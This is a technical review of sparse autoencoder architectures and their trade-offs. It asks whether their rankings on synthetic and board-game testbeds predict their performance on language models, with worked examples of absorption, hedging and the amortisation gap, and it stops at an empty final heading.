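# Do sparse autoencoder rankings on ground-truth testbeds predict performance on language models?

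## Sparse autoencoders, their architectures, and what it means for a ranking to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the larger network computes as it processes an input. The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as punctuation or female first names. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into parts people can understand.

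Researchers have proposed many sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs since 2023, but it is hard to establish which works best on a language model because nobody knows the true components of the model's activations. Researchers therefore also compare designs on ground-truth testbeds, where they know all or some of the components. These testbeds use either synthetic data or small transformers trained on the moves of chess and Othello games. Such tests can be faster than tests on language models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could train an SAE on their synthetic data in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. In *SAEBench*, a suite of language-model tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) allowed one to two hours per SAE for scoring alone. A faster test helps researchers choose a design only if the design that does best on it also tends to do best on language models.

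### Features, directions and superposition

Reading a language model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire in several unrelated contexts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that the natural unit is a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the directions of the two features. The activation vector has to be linear in the feature strengths, but a feature may be a very complicated function of the input text.

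A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though their directions then overlap somewhat. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and demonstrated it with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones on an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

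Neighbouring directions in a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Sparsity makes this interference tolerable because, when few features are active at once, the overlaps rarely add up and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced these toy models, thought it very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

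An SAE is meant to undo the packing. In an early attempt on language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found directions that automated ratings scored as easier to interpret than those from alternative methods. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions that SAEs assume. An activation $x$ must equal $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions of unit length, far more numerous than the dimensions of $x$. No two columns may overlap by more than a small $\varepsilon$, and only a few entries of $z$ may differ from zero. The paper also collects evidence that real networks do not always meet these conditions. For instance, days of the week seem to occupy several dimensions together, and a network trained on a simple copying task built "onion-like" representations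 that no linear readout can recover. Synthetic data usually meet the conditions by construction, which is one obvious reason why different designs might do best on a testbed and on a language model.

### The common form

Nearly all SAEs share a skeleton. Take an activation $x$ and an SAE with $m$ latents, where $m$ (the width) is normally much larger than the number of dimensions of $x$. The encoder computes one pre-activation $z_i$ per latent, a firing rule $\sigma$ decides which latents fire and how strongly, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

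$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the learned direction of latent $i$. Training minimises, over a large sample of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the use of many latents. Some designs add the third to keep latents from "dying", which means they stop activating on any input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and used countermeasures.

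Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

so that a perfect SAE scores 1 and an SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 0. At a fixed width, a lower L0 normally costs explained variance. Most new designs began as attempts to get a better bargain between the two.

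### Which latents fire

The original design, the ReLU SAE, sets negative pre-activations to zero and passes positive ones through unchanged. Its penalty is the L1 norm, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Designers would prefer to penalise L0, but they use L1 because a count gives no useful gradient. L1 penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks all of them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose true strength is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

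Their gated SAE was meant to cure shrinkage by separating two jobs of the encoder, deciding whether a latent fires and estimating how strongly:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[z^{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(z^{\text{mag}})$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $z^{\text{gate}}$, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. Because a hard on/off switch passes no gradient back, an auxiliary loss term trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate and magnitude paths share their encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the second path adds few parameters.

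Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and zeroes the rest, and its loss is the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary term against dead latents. Dropping the penalty also eliminates shrinkage. Perhaps more useful in daily work, researchers can set L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs for language models, gives every latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

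$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \qquad f_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

JumpReLU SAEs are designed to reduce false positives. With ReLU, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and the pre-activation is often slightly above zero when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias would remove these false positives but would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount. JumpReLU instead sets pre-activations below a threshold $\theta_i$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sparsity penalty, $\lambda \|f\|_0$, is proportional to the number of active latents. The threshold is hard to train because, on almost every input, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ has no effect and the gradient is zero. However, the expected loss over many inputs varies smoothly with the threshold, and its slope depends on pre-activations close to $\theta_i$. The training procedure therefore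 estimates the slope from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold (a straight-through estimator). A gated SAE with shared encoder directions is mathematically also a JumpReLU SAE, but it is trained with a different loss.

TopK uses $k$ latents on every input, however simple. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. The resulting SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs that used few latents were the beginning-of-text marker, whose activation carries little information.

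Another variant, p-annealing, changes only the sparsity penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active features. Researchers can use p-annealing with either ReLU or gated SAEs.

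### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has four latents. Input A gives the pre-activations 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and -0.4, and input B gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and -1.0. SAEs trained under different rules would produce different pre-activations, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of the rule.

| Firing rule | Survivors on A | Survivors on B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 |
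| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 |

TopK keeps exactly two latents per input, so it discards A's 0.3 but keeps B's smaller 0.2. BatchTopK keeps four latents across the two inputs. The four largest of the eight values are 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so A keeps three latents and B keeps one. Implementations often apply a ReLU before the ranking, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does, which prevents negative values from being kept when $k$ is large.

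B keeps only one activation partly because of the other input in its batch. If B had shared the batch with a copy of itself, it would have kept both 0.8 and 0.2. To remove this dependence, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training, which they estimate by averaging the smallest nonzero activation kept in each of many batches. A threshold of 0.25, applied to each input separately, would reproduce the BatchTopK row of the table, and so would a JumpReLU SAE with all its thresholds at 0.25. At inference, then, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. Small differences between the two on a given testbed probably don't deserve much attention.

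### Hierarchy: Matryoshka and matching pursuit

The Matryoshka design addresses absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific latent covers. Absorption can occur when features form hierarchies, as with commas and punctuation marks. Suppose a network has one direction for "punctuation" and another for "comma", both active at each comma. An SAE with a latent for each direction fires two latents there. If the comma latent instead learns the sum of both directions, the punctuation latent can stay silent on commas. The reconstruction is identical and L0 is lower, so the training objective favours the wrong solution. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) shows a real case in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words. In a 1,000-latent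 SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a new latent covered that name.

Their remedy is a change to the loss. A Matryoshka SAE has a series of nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$, and the first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

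Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. Suppose the smallest group contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent. If the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, the smallest group's reconstruction lacks the punctuation direction, and the loss rises. Early latents therefore tend to be general and later ones specific, though reconstruction gets slightly worse. The nested losses work with any firing rule. Bussmann and colleagues used ReLU on toy data and BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. SAEBench and SynthSAEBench both test the BatchTopK version, so plain BatchTopK is the fair baseline for a Matryoshka score. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested losses do not guarantee that separate training runs reuse the same valuable latents.

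Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their matching pursuit SAE has no encoder matrix. It starts with the residual $r_0 = x$ and at each step picks the latent whose direction $d_i$ has the largest product with the residual, then subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$j = \arg\max_i \ d_i^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j^\top r_t)\, d_j$$

After $k$ steps the chosen latents and their coefficients form the code, and the training loss is the squared length of what is left over. The second choice depends on the first, so a single list of pre-activations, like the one in the table above, is not enough to determine which latents are chosen.

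To see the difference, let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and let the input be $(2, 0.5)$. The input's dot products with the three directions are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. A TopK encoder with these directions and $k = 2$ selects the first two latents, although the second product is high mainly because $d_2$ overlaps with $d_1$. Matching pursuit selects $d_1$ first and subtracts its contribution, leaving a residual of $(0, 0.5)$. The residual's dot products with the directions are 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so matching pursuit selects $d_3$ next and reconstructs the input exactly.

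The design targets hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but sibling directions may overlap. Costa and colleagues found that existing SAEs could not capture this structure faithfully. Users can also change $k$ after training, because each extra step can only reduce the error.

### Why language models offer no answer key

Ranking SAEs requires a standard of success. Explained variance at a given L0 is easy to measure anywhere, but it can fail to distinguish right latents from wrong ones, as in the comma example, where both sets reconstructed the input equally well. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible activation, without revealing anything.

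The proper standard would be a list of the features that the model actually represents, but nobody has one for a language model. More labelled text would not provide it, because labels record properties that people thought of, and a model may represent others or divide the familiar ones differently. Researchers have not even settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and worked with the one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to an existing model.

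Researchers therefore use proxy metrics. Gao and colleagues measured how well the best single latent solved each of 61 classification tasks, but acknowledged that this rests on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". SAEBench combines eight metrics. Synthetic data makes proxies unnecessary because researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones (the MCC score) and the firing of latents with that of true features (latent F1). Board games fall between language models and synthetic data. The rules of chess determine which of twelve kinds of piece is on which of 64 squares, which alone gives 768 properties to check, but this list is still the researchers' guess at what the network represents.

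Any test of transfer therefore compares a measure of feature recovery, complete or partial, with a proxy. When the two disagree, the testbed may be unrealistic or the proxy may be poor, and the disagreement alone is not enough to determine which.

### Three things "transfer" can mean

The weakest useful claim is that the same architecture ranks first both on the testbed and on language models, which is enough for someone who only has to pick one SAE. A stronger claim is that the full order agrees, which matters to anyone who wants to discard weak candidates early or judge whether a small modification helps. The usual measure of this agreement is the Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

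Rank correlation doesn't show whether the same architecture is best on a testbed and on a language model. Suppose five architectures rank A, B, C, D, E on a testbed and A, E, D, C, B on a language model. A is best on both, but the Spearman correlation is zero. If instead only A and B swap places, the correlation is 0.9, but A is best on the testbed and B is best on the language model.

The best architecture on language models may depend on the metric. In SAEBench at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK has the best trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction, while Matryoshka leads on most of the metrics for concept detection and disentanglement. Anyone claiming that the same architecture wins on testbeds and language models therefore has to specify the metric. Comparing full rankings also requires scores precise enough to separate neighbouring architectures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks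 Reliable?* (2026) measured reseed noise, the spread in scores when the same SAE is evaluated again with a different random seed, and found that it ranges from 0.3% of the score or less on some SAEBench metrics to 39% on another.

The remaining sense of transfer is that the same failures appear in both settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to language models, and they cite five phenomena that occur in both. Three concern relative standing: Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs have poor latents despite good reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally. The other two are weaknesses of SAEs in general, namely that their latents detect concepts less well than supervised classifiers do, and that raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision. Reproducing these weaknesses in synthetic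 data lets researchers study the causes, but it gives no reason to prefer one architecture over another, because every architecture shares them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend their benchmark as a lower-bound test, arguing that an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a reasonable way to rule out SAEs, but passing is only weak evidence that an SAE will work in harder conditions. The argument is weaker as support for rankings, because an architecture built for nonlinear structure cannot show its advantage on data without that structure, and might rank higher on a language model.

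### Equal L0 and equal width

In the worked example, the ReLU rule kept three latents per input and JumpReLU kept one and a half. If the ReLU SAE reconstructed better, the likely cause would be that it had twice as many active latents. Reconstruction gets easier as L0 grows and becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) reports that many of its other metrics also correlate strongly with sparsity, and it advises training each architecture at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. The ranking of architectures can also change with L0, and Matryoshka often loses its lead above 200.

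Matching L0 takes work because only the TopK family lets a researcher set it directly. For ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the researcher has to adjust $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0. Bussmann and colleagues object in the BatchTopK paper that the original JumpReLU comparison used the nearest available SAEs from a sweep, and so compared SAEs with "significantly different sparsity levels". To match L0, Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained SAEs, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches its target.

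Width matters for similar reasons. More latents make a low reconstruction error easier to reach, so Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across widths. Increasing width also improves some aspects of latent quality and worsens others. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features into one latent, and that this gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. In SAEBench, absorption got worse as width increased, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A mismatch in width can therefore make an architecture look better or worse, depending on the metric.

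A training step for a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation than one for a ReLU SAE of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baseline 50% more latents. The gated SAE still had the better trade-off. Width can't be matched exactly between a testbed and a language model, because the match depends on width relative to the number of true features, and nobody knows that number for a language model. SynthSAEBench recommends 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, on the assumption that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features.

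## Theory and small synthetic experiments: which data suits which architecture

The ranking of two SAEs with the same width and L0 can reverse from one dataset to another. An SAE's firing rule limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. If the inputs that contain a feature fill a differently shaped region, training cannot produce a clean latent for that feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these shapes for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and presents small synthetic datasets designed to make these SAEs fail. Other researchers have built similar datasets with hierarchical or correlated features.

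### The region where a latent fires

A latent's pre-activation is linear in the input, so a ReLU latent fires on a half-space, meaning every input on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. Either kind of latent can therefore match a feature only if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't.

A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its firing depends on the other latents. Ignoring biases, doubling the length of an input doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged. The inputs on which a latent fires therefore form a set of cones with their tips at the origin, and TopK separates features by angle. Its fixed $k$ suits data where every feature needs about the same number of dimensions.

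Hindupur and colleagues put the rules in a common form, as maps from the pre-activations $z$ to the nearest point of some set $S$:

$$\sigma(z) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - z\|_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, $S$ contains only those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a shifted step function, both of which are maps of the same kind. An encoder can return only the codes its rule allows, so each architecture solves its own restricted version of the sparse coding problem.

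| Firing rule | A latent fires on | Suitable data | Unsuitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | a half-space | features that a flat boundary separates | a weak feature surrounded by strong ones |
| TopK | a set of cones | features at different angles, all of equal dimension | features of very different dimension |

### Two toys that break different rules

The first dataset has six clusters of points in a plane, one per feature. The cluster centres are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3. The three distant centres form a triangle with the near ones inside it. Any half-plane that contains a near centre therefore also contains at least one distant centre, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from all the others.

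Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on these points and scored how well the best latents picked out each cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK did fairly poorly on both, which is a little surprising because it separates by angle and the clusters are 60 degrees apart. However, they tested TopK with between 4 and 64 active latents on two-dimensional data, so its poor scores may be due as much to the choice of $k$ as to the TopK rule itself.

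The second dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with equal total variance but dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, the six-dimensional cluster needed $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the larger clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters at nearly all settings. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which can also vary the number of latents per input and might have reached 80% too.

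Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE to handle both datasets. Their SpaDE compares the input with a set of learned points $W_i$ and computes

$$f = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, \|x - W_i\|_2^2\big)$$

Sparsemax returns the vector nearest to its input whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Many of the entries are usually zero, and the number of zeros can vary between inputs. A SpaDE latent fires near its own point, so its region can be a small patch anywhere in the space. On the six clusters, SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1.0 for both the near and the distant cluster. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* describes a choice between treating concepts as directions, with reconstructions in an unbounded cone, and treating them as points, with reconstructions in a bounded polytope. SpaDE belongs with the point-based methods because its codes sum to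 1.

Beating rival SAEs on synthetic data built to expose their weaknesses is a fairly easy test for a new design. Hindupur and colleagues went further and trained SAEs on a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial English-like grammar. SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and TopK needed a different $k$ for different parts of speech. The researchers reused the SpaDE settings that had worked on the synthetic clusters, but had to run a new sweep for the other SAEs because their settings did not carry over. SpaDE also had the best latents on DINOv2, an image model. None of the experiments used a pretrained language model, so it is still a conjecture that SpaDE would lead on one.

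The clusters also differ from the data SAEs are supposed to handle. Each point belongs to exactly one cluster, while an activation under superposition is a sum of several features. The authors acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts.

### The amortisation gap

Sums of features cause a different problem, which affects the encoder. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input. An SAE encoder replaces this search with one fixed function, which statisticians call amortisation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts (2026)* states that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

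O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can't meet this condition under superposition. An example with three features shows why. Their unit directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the dot product of any two is $-0.5$, and the encoder uses the same three directions.

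- On $d_1$ alone, the pre-activations are 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct.
- On $d_1 + d_2$, they are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$. ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), although the correct code is (1, 1, 0).

Other weights don't help. Latent 1 must return 1 on both $d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$, so its weights must be perpendicular to $d_2$ and, by the same argument, to $d_3$. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with zero weights can't respond to $d_1$.

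The general proof assumes $N$ features in $M < N$ dimensions, at least two of which can occur together. Feeding the encoder each feature alone gives an $N \times N$ table of pre-activations, with one row per feature. For the encoder to get every pair right, all the entries off the diagonal must be zero, which gives the table rank $N$. But the encoder receives only $M$ numbers per input, so the rank cannot exceed $M$. The contradiction holds even when $M$ is at least $K \log(N/K)$ for $K$ active features, which is large enough for a proper search to recover the code.

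This is a worst-case result about exact strengths. In the example, the right two latents fire at half strength, so a score such as latent F1 would show no error. O'Neill and colleagues note that their theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that simple autoencoders recover most codes when the data follow a suitable random distribution. The proof concerns ReLU, but TopK and JumpReLU pass the surviving pre-activations through unchanged, so the argument about strengths seems to apply to them too. Iterative encoders can avoid the problem. On $d_1 + d_2$, matching pursuit reaches strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 after two steps, and both approach 1 if it continues.

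To see how much the gap matters, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE, an SAE with a deeper encoder (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), sparse coding, and an SAE whose codes they optimised separately for each input after training. They scored the methods mainly by the correlation between recovered and true feature strengths, after matching latents to features.

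When the true codes were available for training, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. With only the true directions available, the SAE with optimised codes scored highest. In the realistic case, where both are unknown, sparse coding beat the other three methods by more than 10%, and the SAE and the MLP were nearly level. When some features were much more common than others, all the methods' scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, but their ranking stayed the same.

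The ranking changed on a language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three of the methods on GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents each. They asked GPT-4o to explain 500 latents per method and then predict from the explanations where each latent would fire. The MLP's median F1 was 0.83. Sparse coding, which won on synthetic data, got about 0.6, no better than the plain SAE, so anyone who had used the synthetic results to choose a method for GPT-2 would have chosen wrongly. They attribute this to poor training of their sparse coding method, which is plausible, since they had not tuned it for that scale. It also ended with an effective L0 of about 19, compared with 36 for the SAE and 31 for the MLP. Finally, the synthetic score measures recovery of known features, while the GPT-2 score measures ease of explanation.

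### Hierarchy and absorption

Absorption can occur even when feature directions are perpendicular and the SAE has a latent for every feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four perpendicular features and a ReLU SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. But when one of the rarer features (the child) occurred only together with the common one (its parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of both directions.

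They also proved what the comma example suggested, that the training loss rewards this. Write $f_p$ and $f_c$ for the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder | Decoder | Fires on $f_p$ | Fires on $f_p + f_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_p - \delta f_c$ | $f_p$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Child latent | $f_c$ | $f_c + \delta f_p$ | 0 | 1 |

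When both features are present, the reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore has no influence on $\delta$. The L1 penalty does. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the average sum of activations is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

Training pushes $\delta$ towards 1. The proof assumes the child latent's direction can grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$, but many SAEs restrict directions to unit length. In those SAEs, the child latent would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ instead, and the sparsity penalty with full absorption would be about 0.27, still below the 0.30 without absorption. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ active latents to represent something else, and Chanin and colleagues found that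 it affects them too.

Messier data weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired on some inputs with the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

The same paper found absorption in language models. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, a latent identified tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and carried part of the "starts with S" direction. Once that part was removed, switching that latent off no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter. All of the several hundred SAEs tested showed absorption, with more of it at greater width and lower L0. Most of these were JumpReLU SAEs. The few L1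 and TopK SAEs, trained for the paper on Llama and Qwen models, show that absorption occurs there too, but they are not enough to rank the architectures.

The nested losses of a Matryoshka SAE change the sum. Suppose that the first prefix contains only the parent latent, and that each prefix has its own reconstruction error and L1 penalty, with weight $\lambda$. In the example above, the average losses are:

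| Loss term | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Error, parent latent alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| L1 penalty, both latents | $0.30\lambda$ | $0.25\lambda$ |
| L1 penalty, parent latent alone | $0.25\lambda$ | $0.20\lambda$ |
| Total | $0.05 + 0.55\lambda$ | $0.10 + 0.45\lambda$ |

If the parent latent does not fire on the 5% of inputs with both features, the first prefix reconstructs nothing there, and the squared error on those inputs is 2 instead of 1. Absorption then lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chanin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00003 in their toy model, far below that threshold.

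In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on a tree of 20 features, where each feature could occur only if its parent did. They gave both a plain ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE 20 latents. In the plain SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing, and its directions matched the true ones with only small overlaps. The comparison is not quite clean, because only the Matryoshka SAE had a controller that steered L0 to its true value of 1.2338. The plain SAE was also the only baseline. *From Flat to Hierarchical* later extended the same code to matching pursuit and BatchTopK.

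Bussmann and colleagues then found the predicted difference on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Both used the same firing rule, so the nested losses are the likely cause. Of the toy models in this section, this one is the strongest candidate for having predicted a ranking on a language model, though only for absorption, the failure it was built to show.

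### Correlation and hedging

The parent-child example also shows a problem with SAEs that have too few latents to give each feature its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on data with the same probabilities, where the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent, but it also mixed in some of the child. Its cosine similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent.

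The reason is that squared error favours several mediocre reconstructions over one perfect one. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, and the latent always fires at the best strength, the average error is

$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error that tilting adds on inputs with only the parent. For a small tilt, it grows with the square of the angle, while the reduction in the second term grows with the angle itself, so some tilt always lowers the total error. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The child's share is then $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$, close to the quarter that the trained SAE reached.

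A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child never occurs without the parent and the tilted latent fires no more often than a correct one. Chanin and colleagues went on to vary the relation between the two features:

- With independent features, the latent was correct, but the decoder's bias absorbed some of the untracked feature.
- With positive correlation (the second feature occurred on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without), an L1 weight of 0.001 led to mixing and a weight of 0.1 prevented it.
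- With negative correlation, the latent learned a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty made no difference.

An SAE with two latents recovered both features in the positive and negative cases.

To look for hedging in language models, the authors trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the enlarged and the original version. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should draw the foreign component out of it, and the change should lie along the new latent's direction. Their hedging degree averages this over the $L$ old latents:

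$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|\text{Proj}(\Delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\| - \|\text{Proj}(\Delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\| \Big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the enlarged SAE and in the original. The second term subtracts what 64 random directions would pick up by chance. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs. The paper's explanation is that the L1 penalty may suppress hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. If so, L1 SAEs, the oldest design, have an advantage here over the newer BatchTopK SAEs.

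Matryoshka SAEs do worse still, because each inner prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE. In the absorption example, the first prefix is exactly the single latent above, and its loss tilts the parent latent 13 degrees away from the parent feature. The outer loss reduces this tilt, since the parent latent must also reconstruct the parent alone within the full SAE. When the two reconstruction errors are weighted equally, their sum is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They improved the balance by tuning the weights of the nested losses, though both problems remained.

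### A wrongly set L0

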